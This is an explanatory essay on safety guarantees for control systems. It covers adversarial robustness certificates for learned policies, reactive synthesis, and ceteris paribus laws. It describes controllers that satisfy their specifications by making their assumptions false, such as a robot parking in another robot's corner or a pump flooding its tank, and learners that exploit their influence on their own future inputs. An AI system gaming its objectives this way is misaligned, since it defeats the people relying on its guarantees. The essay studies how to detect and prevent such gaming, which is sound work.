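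Designers can also calculate a budget and put it into a contract. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si et al., 2025) defines a component's resilience as the largest disturbance under which it still meets its specification. For two connected components, the paper's algorithm calculates the first one's resilience and turns it into a limit on what the second may do. It then calculates the second one's resilience under this stricter specification, imposes a matching limit on the first, and repeats until nothing changes. If the algorithm stops, the resulting assumptions are the largest of their kind that the two components can satisfy together. For the tank, an operator who needs 19 further steps to close the gate can work backwards to an allowable excess of 0.05 m per step.

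### Budgets for learned policies

Learned policies can be very sensitive to small changes in their inputs. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites tests of OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Changes of at most 16 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, too small for people to notice, cut its success rate from 95% to under 5%. An interference budget for such a network would specify how much its input can change without changing its action.

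Randomized smoothing is the usual way to obtain such a guarantee. It adds random noise to the input and picks the action that the network chooses most often. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which borrows the method for another purpose, defines the certified radius as the largest change to the input under which this choice is guaranteed to stay the same.

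1. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each measurement. Suppose that under this noise the network chooses "pump" with probability p, and that all its other actions together have probability 1 − p.
2. An attacker shifts the input by a distance r. For the defender, the worst possible network is one that chooses "pump" only while the noise in the direction of the shift stays below a threshold. (This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics.) Since "pump" has probability p without the attack, the threshold must be σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.
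3. The shift uses up r of that distance, so the probability of "pump" falls at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
4. "Pump" is still the most likely action while this probability is above one half, which means while r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The radius is therefore r = σΦ⁻¹(p). If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and r is about 0.58. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether certificates make models secure, gives the general formula, r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely actions. When p₂ is 1 − p₁, this reduces to the first formula. The designers estimate these probabilities from samples, so they have to use a cautious estimate and state how confident they are in it.

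A simple pump controller shows that the radius can be exact. Suppose the network turns the pump on when the reading is 8 m or more and off otherwise. If the reading is 8.58 m and the noise is 0.25 m, the network chooses "pump" 99% of the time, and an attacker has to lower the reading by just over 0.58 m to change the smoothed choice. The method's great attraction is that the calculation uses nothing about the network except these probabilities. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes, it works on any classifier without modification, so the network can be large or opaque.

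Having a radius for each step does not by itself guarantee anything about a whole run. If the action provably stayed the same at every step, the run would stay the same too. But suppose the radius is at least 0.58 m at every step except one, when the level is 8.02 m and the radius is 0.02 m. An attacker who waits for that step can keep the pump off with a change just over 0.02 m. The water then rises to levels that the original run never reached, for which nobody has calculated a radius. *CertVLA* (2026), which develops certified defences for robot policies such as OpenVLA, makes the same point: a certificate for one prediction does not cover states that the robot reaches later.

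*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) shows that the standard proof fails when an attacker can adapt during a run. The derivation above assumes that an attack shifts the bell curve of noisy inputs without changing its shape. But an attacker who sees the first noisy reading and the action that follows can choose the second change in response, so the readings over the whole run no longer follow a shifted bell curve.

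Their solution gives the attacker a single budget B for the whole run, calculated by squaring the size of each step's change, adding the squares and taking the square root. The attacker may spend it at any time and in response to anything that has happened. If a run succeeds with probability p under the noise alone, they prove that it succeeds under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

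The formula matches step 3 above, but p now refers to the success of a whole run, and individual actions may change along the way. In the proof, the worst attacker spends the entire budget on the first reading. A real attacker on a game of Pong would wait until the ball was near the paddle, but the bound has to cover every possible game, including one in which the first reading decides everything. With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.99, the guarantee weakens as follows:

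| Attacker's budget for the run, B | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.05 |

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four simple games and control tasks. In Pong and in Cartpole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the average score that the method guaranteed under any attack within the budget was better than the score an undefended controller got under one practical attack. The Pong result was for a single round of about 100 steps, and they report that the certificates did not scale to a full game.

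Later work has improved the certificates more than it has widened their use. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) builds on policy smoothing and trains policies to maximise their certified radius. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a score that penalises variable results as well as low averages. They found that training a policy to avoid risk generally raised the certified score, especially for large budgets, but that too much caution lowered it again. They tested this on a simulated lunar landing, Cartpole and a stylised machine-replacement problem. Their derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, whereas Kumar and colleagues proved that this was the worst case for their own bound.

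CertVLA covers much larger policies and uses a different kind of budget. It limits the part of the camera image that an attacker can alter and allows any visible change within that region. This budget is closer to Fawzi's count of corrupted sensors than to a certified radius. It suits physical attacks better because someone who puts a sticker on a table chooses where it goes and has no reason to keep its colours faint.

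The certificate may also apply to a controller that nobody uses. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing its policies with σ = 0.10 cut their success rate to about 65% even without an attack. The paper therefore deploys the unsmoothed policy and treats the certificate as a check on how smoothly that policy behaves. This is reasonable, but a buyer who saw only the certified radius would have a guarantee about a different controller from the one in the machine.

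### When the interference exceeds the budget

The obvious objection is that an attacker can exceed the budget, and critics of all conditional claims add that the attacker chooses whether to do so. Some guarantees fail all at once when the budget is exceeded. If a pump controller uses the middle reading from three gauges, one corrupted gauge can do no harm. But two corrupted gauges that both read 7 m set the middle reading to 7 m, whatever the true level, and the pump may stay off until the tank overflows. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a preprint by an industry author, Al-Eryani (2026) finds that guarantees for monitored learned controllers also fail discontinuously once corruption exceeds what the measurements can tolerate.

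Defenders of budgets accept this but reply that a stated limit is still better than an unstated one. An owner who knows that three gauges tolerate one corruption can decide whether to pay for five. A claim that holds "unless the sensors are tampered with" gives the same owner no reason to buy even a second gauge. This reply works well where people can count what the budget measures. Somebody can inspect three gauges, find out who has access to each, and judge how likely it is that an attacker could reach two.

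It works less well for a certified radius. A radius of 0.58 measures the combined change to all the inputs, and few owners could say whether an attacker is likely to exceed it. The radius can also seem larger than it is. Spread evenly over a small grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, it allows each pixel to change by less than 2 levels out of 255. A change of 16 levels in every pixel, the limit in the OpenVLA tests, has a combined size of about 5.3, nine times the radius.

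Designers can sometimes make a claim survive more interference by requiring less of the controller. The controller can prevent an overflow without knowing the level, by running the pump at full rate whenever any of the three gauges reads 8 m or more. If the pump is not at full rate, every gauge reads less than 8 m. As long as one gauge is sound, the true level is then below 8 + e, and the original proof still holds. The budget therefore rises from one corrupted gauge to two. However, an attacker who controls a single gauge can keep the pump running until the tank is empty, which may be just as dangerous if the tank supplies a hospital or a fire main.

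## The view that a controller must not be allowed to break its own assumptions

A pump can cause a tank to overflow by draining it too far. Suppose an automatic refill gate upstream opens when the level falls below 2 m and stays open until an operator closes it by hand. With the gate open, the inflow is 3 m per step instead of at most 1 m. When there is no inflow, one step of pumping lowers the level from 2.9 m to 1.9 m, and the gate opens. Even if the pump then runs at full rate, the level rises by 2 m per step, to 3.9, 5.9, 7.9 and 9.9 m, and the tank overflows on the fifth step.

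The tank's contract assumes an inflow of at most 1 m per step. The controller's own pumping made that assumption false that day, without any tampering or wear, so the contract was vacuously true. The network from the original proof could do the same, since its verified property does not restrict pumping at readings below 8 m.

Some engineers therefore accept a conditional claim only if whoever makes it has made sure that the controller cannot satisfy it by breaking the claim's assumptions. Most of their evidence comes from reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a written specification.

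### How a synthesis tool finds the loophole

In reactive synthesis, engineers don't write the control program. They write down assumptions about the environment and guarantees for the controller, and a tool searches for a controller that satisfies

assumptions → guarantees

whatever the environment does. The tool treats this as a game between the controller and the environment. The controller wins if the guarantees hold, but it also wins if the assumptions fail, and nothing in the formula favours one kind of win over the other.

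Bloem and colleagues compare the situation to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by working hard, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Their formal example has two signals. The environment controls r, a request, and the system controls g, a grant:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

- G means "at every step from now on", and F means "now or at some later step". GF r therefore means that requests keep coming forever.
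- X means "at the next step".
- ¬r W g means "no request until there is a grant". If no grant ever comes, it means no request ever.

In words, if requests keep coming forever and the environment never repeats a request before receiving a grant, the system grants every request one step later.

A system that never grants anything satisfies this formula, because after the first request the environment must break one of the assumptions. If it sends another request before a grant, it breaks the assumption about repeating requests. If it waits for a grant, which never comes, it breaks the assumption that requests keep coming.

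Bloem and colleagues also express the problem as payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters. Three of their schemes compare as follows:

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Plain implication | Extra credit for the guarantees | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| hold | fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| fail | hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| fail | fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain implication, the flood from the refill gate scores as well as a tank that works perfectly. Extra credit for meeting the guarantees helps when the controller can still meet them. When it can't, it scores 1 if it breaks an assumption and 0 if it doesn't, so the scoring still rewards breaking one. The cooperative scheme reverses that ranking, but it doesn't forbid breaking an assumption, because meeting a guarantee by breaking one scores 0.75, while missing the guarantee with the assumptions intact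 scores 0.25.

### Four goals for a controller

The same paper sets out four goals, which for the tank come to this:

- Be correct. The controller keeps the level below 10 m whenever the assumptions hold.
- Don't be lazy. The controller does as well as it can even when the assumptions fail. If the tank stands at 8 m and rain raises the inflow to 1.1 m for one step, full pumping still prevents an overflow, so the controller should pump.
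- Never give up. Sometimes the controller cannot secure the guarantee against the worst case, but it should still try. With the refill gate open, the pump will lose in the end if nobody closes the gate. An operator might close it in time, so the pump should keep running.
- Cooperate. The controller lets the environment meet the assumptions, or helps it to. Here that means keeping the level at or above 2 m.

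The plain implication ensures only correctness. The k-resilient controllers of the interference-budget view are one way to address laziness. For hopeless situations, Bloem and colleagues describe a method in which the controller tracks whether the environment is actually behaving like the worst-case opponent, and calls a human operator a set number of steps before a failure becomes possible. An alarm when the refill gate opened would give the operator four steps to close it, as long as the pump was running.

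None of the eleven approaches compared met all four goals. The goals can also conflict with engineers' wish for a simple controller. A tool that minimises the size of the synthesised circuit may use any freedom the specification leaves to produce a circuit that does nothing after a violation, because it is smaller than one that copes with the violation.

### A stricter reading of "if"

Many synthesis tools accept only specifications in a restricted form called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, which makes the search much faster. They also use a stricter version of the implication, which closes part of the loophole.

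The stricter reading depends on the difference between safety and liveness. A safety property forbids something, such as a level above 10 m, so any violation happens at a definite step. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, so no finite record can prove a violation. Under the GR(1) reading, the system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The system that never grants anything now loses, because it breaks "grant every request one step later" immediately after the first request, before the environment has broken any safety assumption.

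But suppose the guarantee is only that the system eventually grants every request:

G(r → X F g)

This is a liveness guarantee, so a system that never grants anything does not break it at any particular step. Bloem and colleagues point out that the system can therefore still meet its specification by making its own assumptions fail.

The tank's controller satisfies the stricter reading for another reason, even though the inflow limit and the level limit are both safety properties. A controller violates the GR(1) reading if it fails first and relies on the environment to fail afterwards. The tank's controller makes the environment fail first, because the inflow exceeds its limit as soon as the gate opens and the tank overflows several steps later.

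### Assumptions that the controller cannot break

Another remedy is to write better assumptions. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) start from specifications that no system can meet and compute an assumption that would make them achievable. The environment must be able to satisfy this assumption whatever the system does.

One example is a system that must keep an output on until an input arrives. The system cannot make the input arrive, so the specification is impossible without an assumption, and a suitable one is "the input eventually arrives". Assuming "the output is on at some point" also makes the specification technically achievable, because the system can falsify that assumption by keeping the output off forever. The requirement rules this assumption out because no environment can turn the output on.

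An assumption can also be too generous to the system even if the system cannot falsify it. Chatterjee and colleagues met a more complicated form of the following problem when they specified real hardware. A circuit must eventually grant every request, but it must not issue a grant immediately after a "cancel" signal. An environment that cancels at every step makes this impossible. Assuming that the environment never cancels solves the problem, but the resulting circuit would ignore the cancel signal. It is better to assume that after a request the environment eventually stops cancelling, at least until it sees a grant.

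Chatterjee and colleagues would like the weakest assumption that works, but there may not be a single weakest one. Suppose a system must either keep a lamp on until signal 1 arrives or keep it off until signal 2 arrives. Assuming that signal 1 will come is enough, and so is assuming that signal 2 will come. Assuming only that one of them will come is not enough, because the system cannot determine whether to turn the lamp on. For safety assumptions, they avoid this problem by forbidding only the environment moves after which the system could not meet the specification even with the environment's full cooperation. There is always a unique smallest set of such moves, and a computer can find it quickly. For liveness assumptions, finding the smallest set of conditions is computationally hard.

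The tank's inflow assumption passes their test because it refers only to the inflow, and inflow from a river could stay at or below 1 m per step whatever the pump did. But this site has a refill gate, and a test that considers only the specification cannot account for it.

*Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) includes a model of the environment and calls an assumption compatible with the environment if the controller cannot falsify it from any state of the model. To test this, the assumption is kept, the goal is replaced with "false", and the synthesis tool is run to find a controller. No controller can achieve an impossible goal, so any solution the tool finds, from any state, must work by making the assumption false. For the tank, the test would be whether a controller can guarantee that the level is both above and below 10 m, provided that the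 inflow stays within 1 m. Starting at 1.9 m with the gate open, any controller can guarantee this.

The main example is a factory in which a robot arm moves two types of product between an oven, a drill and a press. The robot must not postpone either type forever, and the designers assume that raw products of both types keep arriving. To keep the model finite, they let each finished product return to the in-tray as a new raw one, so the supply of raw products depends on the robot. A robot that does nothing then satisfies the specification, because raw products stop arriving, which breaks the assumption. The designers fix this by assuming only that each product placed on the out-tray eventually reappears on the in-tray, which the environment can ensure without the robot's help.

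The tank's assumption needs the same kind of repair. "The inflow is at most 1 m per step" becomes "the inflow is at most 1 m per step as long as the level has never been below 2 m". The controller can no longer falsify the assumption by draining the tank, because it doesn't apply once the level has fallen below 2 m. The designers then have to prove that the level never falls that low. Adding a rule that the network must keep the pump off at readings below 4 m is enough.

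- If the gauge reads 4 m or more, the true level is at least 3 m, because the gauge is off by at most 1 m. One step of pumping removes at most 1 m, so the level stays at or above 2 m.
- If the gauge reads less than 4 m, the pump is off and the level does not fall.

So if the tank starts at or above 2 m, the gate never opens, and the original proof applies. Between 4 m and 8 m, the network can still take any action. The new contract also adds the assumptions that the tank starts at or above 2 m and that only the pump removes water. If a village also draws its water from the tank, the gate could open.

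### Controllers that leave the assumptions alone

Compatibility is a strong condition, as Bloem and colleagues remark, because many environments react to the controller. Designers can instead keep an assumption that a controller could break and look for a controller that doesn't. D'Ippolito and colleagues define two grades of this requirement. An assumption-preserving controller never prevents the environment from meeting the assumptions. A best-effort controller may prevent it, but only in situations where every other controller that achieved the goals would have had to as well.

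If the operators had to empty the tank once a year for inspection, a best-effort controller would be allowed to do it but an assumption-preserving one would not, because no controller can empty the tank without opening the gate. D'Ippolito and colleagues prove that every controller satisfying the specification meets both standards if the assumptions are compatible with the environment.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, build a similar condition into the search for a controller. They report that existing tools regularly produce controllers that break assumptions, and give an example from the tool slugs. Two robots share a maze with three columns and two rows, and can change rows only in the middle column. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The designers assume that the other robot keeps visiting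 the lower left and upper right corners, so it cannot block the middle column forever.

The sensible strategy is to wait until the other robot has passed and then cross. In the strategy that slugs produced, the controlled robot waits for the other one to go up, moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false, and the controlled robot no longer has to visit its own corners. If the other robot doesn't move at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage instead, with the same result.

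Majumdar and colleagues require the controller to be non-conflicting, meaning that after any finite history the controller allows, the environment can still continue in some way that meets its liveness assumptions. Their algorithm finds such controllers, and its worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of states, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis. For the maze, it produces the sensible strategy.

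Nobody can judge non-conflict from a single run. Suppose a log shows the controlled robot sitting in the other robot's corner throughout. The log can't show whether it would have moved away if the other robot had come near. An inspector has to examine the strategy, or all the runs that it allows. The condition protects liveness assumptions, so it doesn't cover the tank's inflow limit, which is a safety assumption. It also requires only that the environment have some way to continue, however unlikely.

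*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, by Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, goes further and ranks controllers by how much they cooperate. Its example is a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's commands and guarantees little jitter in the total. It can do this only if the pilot's commands are reasonably steady, but the pilot reacts to the forces already acting on the aircraft. A stabiliser could therefore add forces that provoke the pilot into jerky commands. It would then meet its specification because the assumption about the pilot would be false.

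A further example involves an IT company that has promised a customer that whenever the computer breaks, it will either deliver a new one or repair the old one and include free printing supplies. The promise rests on assumptions, including that any traffic jam on the way to the customer eventually clears. The company can also block the road itself, which the contract does not mention. All the following policies satisfy the contract:

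| What the company does, at every step | Can the assumptions still hold? | Does the customer get what was promised? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and sends nothing | no | no |
| Blocks the road and sends supplies | no | only if the computer recovers by itself |
| Sends a technician and supplies | yes | yes, if the assumptions hold |
| Delivers new computers and blocks the road | no | yes |
| Delivers new computers | yes | yes |

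The ranking sorts controllers into 14 levels by what they can enforce and what they leave possible. The synthesis method finds a controller at the highest level available, and moves to a higher one during operation if the environment behaves helpfully. Designers don't have to list the ways the controller might cooperate. In the worst case, the running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which passes four billion when n is 5. Ordinary synthesis in the same logic has the same worst case, so in theory cooperation adds little to the running time. Both methods are impractical for long specifications.

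### Automatic checks for empty claims

Engineers can also look for the loophole before they build anything. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) call a property vacuous if part of it makes no difference to whether the system satisfies it. A tool can test this by replacing that part with "false" and checking the property again. The circuit that never has a request to acknowledge would still pass. D'Ippolito and colleagues' compatibility test makes the same replacement, but it checks what a controller could do rather than what a finished system does.

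Synthesis starts from a specification, before there is a finished system to test. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* adapts the idea of vacuity to that case, and Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, applied it to benchmark specifications from the research literature. They found that vacuous parts were common and that removing them could make synthesis much faster. Their tool also isolates the elements that make a part vacuous, so the specification's author knows where to look.

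A specification is non-well-separated if the controller can make an environment assumption impossible to meet. This fault is more serious than a vacuous part, which is often just clutter. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) checked 79 specifications and found the fault common. Their tool constructs a strategy that forces the environment to break its assumptions, and identifies a minimal set of assumptions responsible. Spectra, a synthesis system from Tel Aviv University, now includes such a check. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) added a faster check and a way to synthesise "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption, even when the specification allows it.

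The fault also appears when newcomers write specifications. Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 computer science students through a 13-week course in which they wrote controllers for patrolling robots, a robot vacuum cleaner and the traffic lights at a junction. The students produced 88 specifications in 599 versions. The paper lists non-well-separation, specifications that no controller can meet, and long running times among the inherent problems that keep reactive synthesis from fulfilling its promise.

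These results concern academic benchmarks and student projects. They are good evidence that people who write specifications leave the loophole open without noticing, but weaker evidence about how often a deployed controller would use it.

A simple vacuity check detects only claims that are vacuous on every run. It would miss the fault in the tank's contract because the controller escapes its obligations only in dry spells.

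### Whether training finds the same strategies

A synthesis tool accounts for every possible strategy, while training finds only those reached by trial and error. Training also favours the strategy that scores highest, so the result depends heavily on what the designers choose to score.

Suppose a simulated run of the tank lasts 1,000 steps. The level starts at 8 m, the inflow is 0.5 m per step until the gate opens, and each step of full pumping costs 0.001 points for electricity. A careful controller has to pump for about 500 steps to keep the level steady. Another controller pumps for the first 13 steps, which takes the level to 1.5 m and opens the gate, and then switches the pump off for good. The tank overflows three steps later. Their scores are:

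| Controller | One point if the run satisfies the contract | One point if the tank never overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the level steady | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opens the gate and stops pumping | 0.987 | −0.013 |

If the designers score the controller on whether the contract holds, training rewards flooding the tank, because the contract is a conditional that holds whenever the inflow exceeds its limit. Scoring the water level instead avoids this. Few designers would deliberately reward a conditional, but they might discard every run in which the inflow exceeded its limit, on the grounds that the simulator had left its valid range. The controller would then be neither penalized nor rewarded for flooding the tank in those runs.

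A controller can also change the conditions it will face later. If a network trained only on inflows up to 1 m opens the gate, it puts itself in conditions it was not trained for. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They built small test problems in which a learner could do better later by giving up some reward now, although its stated objective covered only the present step. A learner that gave up the reward was therefore exploiting its influence on its own future inputs.

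Meta-learning, an outer training process that adjusts the learning itself, could cause learners to do this, and so could Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. Both kinds of learner passed the tests when the researchers regularly moved them between copies of the environment, so that no learner inherited the consequences of its own actions. The experiments were too small to show how often this behaviour would occur in real machines. But they show that designers can't rule it out from the stated objective alone, because the training method also matters.

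The most practical check for a learned controller may be to rerun any simulation in which an assumption fails, using the same weather but a simple controller in place of the learned one. If the inflow now stays within its limit, the learned controller's actions contributed to the failure. This avoids part of the difficulty with single runs, because the two runs differ only in the controller.

### What the stronger claim requires

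Someone who holds this view would split the claim about the tank into two parts: the controller keeps the level at or above 2 m, and it keeps the level below 10 m provided that the inflow is at most 1 m per step while the gate is closed. An overflow caused by draining the tank would then clearly violate the first part. Under the original wording, people could argue about whether such an overflow refuted the claim.

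The main objection, which also applies to lists of assumptions, is that a designer who has never heard of the refill gate will leave it out of the model, just as another might forget the rain. The compatibility test and repeated simulations will then both pass. The rain does not depend on the controller, but a controller trained on the real tank may discover the gate by trial and error before its designers do.

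## The view that an open-ended exception can still be informative

People often make claims like "the tank stays below 10 m unless something interferes" and learn from them, even though such claims list no assumptions and state no budget, and so look much weaker than the claims in the previous sections. A child who hears that birds can fly has learned something, even though nobody could list all the exceptions, which include penguins and birds with broken wings or oil-soaked feathers.

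Philosophers of science call such generalisations ceteris paribus laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Economists have long used the phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) quotes William Petty, who wrote in 1662 that if new mines made silver twice as easy to get, corn at ten shillings a bushel would be as cheap as it had been at five, "caeteris paribus".

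The philosophers in this debate write about scientific laws, not safety claims, so the applications to the tank below are not theirs. They also treat accidents as interference, so in this section a gauge pipe that bends by chance counts as interference, just as sabotage does.

### False without the clause, empty with it

Lange (1993) sets out the basic problem with the law of thermal expansion. If a metal bar has length L₀ and its temperature changes by ΔT, its length changes by

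ΔL = k L₀ ΔT,

where k is a constant for that metal. As written, the law is false, because the bar will not expand by this amount if someone is hammering one end inwards. Adding "if nobody is hammering the bar" takes care of the hammer but not of a clamp. Adding "if nothing interferes" takes care of everything, but the law may then say only that the bar expands by this amount unless it doesn't.

The tank has the same problem. "The tank stays below 10 m" is false, because sooner or later a gauge will fail. But if "interference" just means whatever makes the water reach 10 m, then "the tank stays below 10 m unless something interferes" is true of every tank, even one without a pump. This is worse than a contract being vacuously true on a day when the gauge is broken. In that case someone can check the gauge and find out that the contract guaranteed nothing that day, but here they can check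 only the water level.

Some uses of the phrase avoid this problem. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguishes comparative clauses, which require other factors to stay the same, from exclusive clauses, which require disturbing factors to be absent. "Other things being equal, more pumping means less water" is comparative, and operators can test it without listing the other things. They could toss a coin each morning to choose between a high and a low pumping rate, then compare the water levels after a few months. The coin spreads rain, river height and everything else evenly between the high-rate and low-rate days, apart from chance differences.

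The tank's safety claim is exclusive, meaning that it requires interference to be absent, not just constant. A steady inflow of 3 m per step keeps other things equal but still floods the tank. The claim is also indefinite, because it does not say what counts as interference. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) call definite clauses "lazy", since the writer could have listed the conditions. The dispute is about indefinite clauses. Strevens (2012) reports in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* that some writers think an exact statement of such a clause would have to be infinitely long.

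### Why the list keeps growing

In *A Note on Prediction and Deduction* (1961), John Canfield and Keith Lehrer gave an early argument that such a list cannot be completed. Their example is a law that a thread breaks if it carries a weight greater than its tensile strength. A magnet above the weight can hold it up, so the law needs the condition that no magnet is present. Other things could also hold up the weight, so the law also needs the condition that nothing else does. That condition is another open-ended clause, and trying to replace it with something definite raises the same problem. Canfield and Lehrer conclude that if scientists had to deduce their predictions from laws and starting conditions, prediction would be impossible.

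Hempel (1988) gives a similar example in *Provisoes*. Someone breaks a bar magnet in two and hangs the halves from long threads, close together and at the same height. They should swing into a straight line, but a draught or another strong magnetic field could prevent it, and the theory of magnetism does not rule these out. The prediction therefore needs what Hempel calls a proviso, an assumption that nothing affects the result except the factors already stated. Weakening the prediction to "the halves will probably line up" does not help, because the theory of magnetism doesn't cover how often draughts occur, just as hydraulics doesn't cover how often spiders get into gauges.

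However, some provisos are short. A prediction of the planets' motion from gravity alone has to exclude every other force, and Hempel at first wonders whether any language could express that. Newton's second law, f = ma, solves the problem because f is the total force on a body, so the proviso is that the total force equals the gravitational force. The tank's contract likewise stops the regress by limiting the total inflow without listing its sources.

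However, Hempel points out that anyone who applies the law still has to assume that they have counted all the forces, just as the tank's operator has to assume that the total includes every source of water. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, therefore stress that Hempel's provisos belong to applications of a theory, not to its laws. In terms of Li and colleagues' formula, the guarantee about the model needs no open-ended exception, so the case for one has to rest on the step from the model to the real tank.

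### Completers

On one view, the clause has content because it stands for conditions that somebody could supply in principle. The philosopher Jerry Fodor calls such a condition a completer. In the simplest version, "A leads to B, other things being equal" is true if there is a condition C such that A and C together guarantee B, but neither does alone. Fodor, who was defending psychology, thought psychologists might have to leave the completers to a more basic science, such as neurology. Similarly, a pump engineer might leave it to a biologist to say when spiders nest in gauges.

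Completers are too easy to find. The philosopher James Woodward showed that on this account "all charged particles accelerate at n metres per second squared" is true for every value of n, because some set of forces would produce that acceleration. The same problem arises with the tank. Suppose the water starts at 12 m, the gauge is accurate and the inflow is exactly 1 m per step. The controller pumps at full rate, and the level stays at 12 m. These conditions complete the law "a tank with this controller stays at 12 m, other things being equal", so both that law and the claim that the tank stays below 10 m count as true.

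A supplier can avoid this result by specifying the completer, but that makes the clause definite. Kowalenko, in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, suggests taking the conditions from the regression model that scientists used to analyse their data. For a tank whose operators have recorded rainfall, river height and air temperature for years, "unless something interferes" would become a set of conditions on those three variables. This makes the claim much more useful, but the conditions cover only the variables that the operators chose to record.

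### Evidence other than the overflow

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a stricter account in 1995. They compare a ceteris paribus clause to a cheque. Whoever states the law promises to explain every exception by citing a factor independent of the law. That person doesn't have to name the factors in advance, but if they can't explain an exception this way, the cheque was no good.

Roughly, a factor counts as independent if it explains something besides the exception. This further fact must not follow logically from the exception, and the exception must not have caused it. After an overflow, the test would work like this:

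- "Someone must have tampered with the gauge, because the tank overflowed" fails. The only evidence of tampering is the overflow.
- "Someone tampered with the gauge, and look, its wiring is soaked" also fails, because the overflow soaked the wiring.
- "The gauge pipe was bent" passes if the bend also explains why the gauge had been reading lower than the measuring rod for weeks.
- "An intruder fed the controller false readings" passes if the intrusion also explains a login from an unknown computer an hour before the overflow.

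The Taum Sauk disaster easily passes the test, because the bent gauge pipes also explain the low readings two months earlier. This should worry a buyer, because the claim "the reservoir won't overfill unless something interferes" counts as true throughout, even though the company already had a written warning. The test separates real interference from excuses, but a claim can pass it and still be useless to the people below the reservoir wall.

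Under this test, a supplier who wants to rely on the exception needs records that an overflow cannot destroy or create, such as a copy of the gauge readings stored somewhere else. Without them, an honest supplier whose tank was sabotaged could not show it.

Earman and Roberts found a serious gap in the account. The supposed law that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal, passes its test, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. A rubber ball does not conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other things about it, such as how it responds to heat. Every exception to the law therefore has an independent explanation, which is why the law passes.

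Suppose a tank's controller never turns on the pump. Whenever the tank overflows, the supplier blames the rain, which also explains why the neighbour's ditch is full. So the claim that this tank stays below 10 m unless something interferes passes as well. The problem is worse with a learned controller. If the network fails to pump at a high reading, its weights explain both the overflow and its behaviour on every other day, so a defect in the product would count as interference with it.

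Schurz proved a more general version of the objection. On Pietroski and Rey's account, a ceteris paribus law means little more than that each success or failure has some deterministic cause that people could identify independently. This is too weak, because the cause need not have anything to do with the law. It is also too strong where real chance is involved. If a random burst of electrical noise corrupts one reading and leaves no other trace, the exception has no independent explanation, so the claim about the tank is false for a reason that has little to do with the controller.

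The obvious repair is to require that A be relevant to B. Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone can explain relevance without relying on the idea of a law, which would make the account circular. This circularity matters more to philosophers than to engineers, who can test whether a controller is relevant by replacing it and observing the water.

### Claims that survive a change

That is close to Woodward's own proposal. Woodward (2002), in *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law*, argues that the main analyses of ceteris paribus laws fail by their own standards, and that sciences such as biology and economics don't need such laws. They need instead generalisations that keep holding when something intervenes on the quantities in them. An intervention sets one variable to a new value and changes other things only through that variable.

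In the version that Woodward developed with Christopher Hitchcock, a generalisation must hold for at least two values that interventions could produce. The wider the range of values for which it holds, the more invariant it is. For the tank, the generalisation could be that whenever the gauge reads 8 m or more,

change in level per step = inflow − 1 m.

Operators can test this by adjusting the upstream gate. At an inflow of 0.4 m the level should fall by 0.6 m, and at 0.9 m it should fall by 0.1 m. A controller that never pumps fails the test because the level rises at both settings.

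The relation also holds outside the limits of the safety claim. The contract guarantees nothing while the refill gate is open, but an operator can still use the relation to work out how long there is to close the gate. The relation would stop holding if the pump lost power, so a full statement would also give the range of supply voltages over which operators have checked it. That statement would replace "unless something interferes" with a list of variables and ranges, which supporters of interference budgets would readily accept.

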